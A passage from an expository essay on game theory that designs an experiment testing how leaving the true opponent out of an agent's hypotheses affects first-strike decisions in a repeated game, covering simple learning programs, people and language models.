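An experiment in which AI models can read each other's code does not show whether better prediction alone would make them cooperate, because a program that reads its opponent's code can reward cooperative code as well as predict its moves. To separate these effects, an experimenter could give one group of models accurate forecasts of their opponents' moves and another group access to their opponents' code.

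### An experiment that would isolate the missing hypothesis

None of these studies isolates the effect of a missing grain of truth. To do that, an experimenter would have to vary whether an agent's hypotheses include its real opponent while keeping the payoffs, instructions and the agent's initial forecast the same.

Simple learning programs would be a good place to start, because the experimenter can choose their hypotheses. Suppose pairs of identical programs play the first-strike game repeatedly until one strikes. Each program counts only the payoff from the current round and assumes that the other strikes at a fixed rate. Programs in the first group consider rates of 0 and 50 per cent, with a prior of 40 per cent on the 0 per cent rate. Those in the second group consider rates of 15 and 50 per cent, with a prior of 57 per cent on the 15 per cent rate. Both groups therefore initially put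 the probability of a strike at 30 per cent.

For twenty rounds, every pair plays with the resilient pair's payoffs. Waiting is the better choice for all of them, so nobody strikes and both groups see the same history. The first group comes to expect almost no risk of a strike. The second group's estimate cannot fall below 15 per cent, the lowest rate it considers. The experimenter then gives half of the pairs in each group the vulnerable pair's payoffs.

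| Group | Expected risk after 20 peaceful rounds | Choice with resilient payoffs | Choice with vulnerable payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers a peaceful opponent | Almost 0% | Wait | Wait |
| Does not consider one | 15% | Wait | Strike |

The forecasts would show whether the difference in hypotheses had the intended effect. Under the logarithmic score from earlier, the first group's total error cannot exceed about 1.3 bits while peace lasts. The second group's total error reaches 5.5 bits after twenty rounds and grows by about 0.23 bits with each further peaceful round.

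The experiment also needs a version in which the missing hypothesis makes agents too trusting. Suppose the programs watch an opponent that strikes in 15 per cent of its encounters with others. Programs that consider rates of 15 and 50 per cent would learn the true rate and strike if they were vulnerable. Programs that consider only 5 and 50 per cent would settle on 5 per cent and wait. Without this version, the experimenter might conclude that missing hypotheses generally cause attacks, when the first version had left out the hypothesis that the opponent was peaceful.

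We can work out these results in advance for simple programs, but not for people or language models, who may react to the doubt itself as well as to the forecast. If the true rate were 15 per cent, the chance of twenty peaceful rounds in a row would be only 4 per cent. After seeing this, a person might suspect that the real opponent was not among the possible opponents they had been told about, and find this either reassuring or alarming.

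To measure that reaction, the experimenter could add a third group that also expects a 15 per cent risk, but has good evidence for that estimate and includes the true opponent among its hypotheses. If the second and third groups gave the same forecast but struck at different rates, this would suggest that doubt about the hypotheses affects the decision to strike independently of the forecast.

Leaving a hypothesis off a written list does not remove it from a person's mind or from a language model. The experimenter would therefore have to ask participants in every round for the probability of the other side's next move. The experimenter has more control over agents that learn by trial and error, and can choose which opponents they meet in training.

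The experiment would need a large sample. By the 2017 study's calculation, 160 people were enough to detect a 20-point difference in attack rates between two groups. Testing whether the effect of a missing hypothesis differs by 20 points between vulnerable and resilient pairs would take about four times as many people, or 640, not counting the third group. Running that many games with language models would be easy, but they should involve many different models, because repeated runs of one model mostly measure that model's habits.
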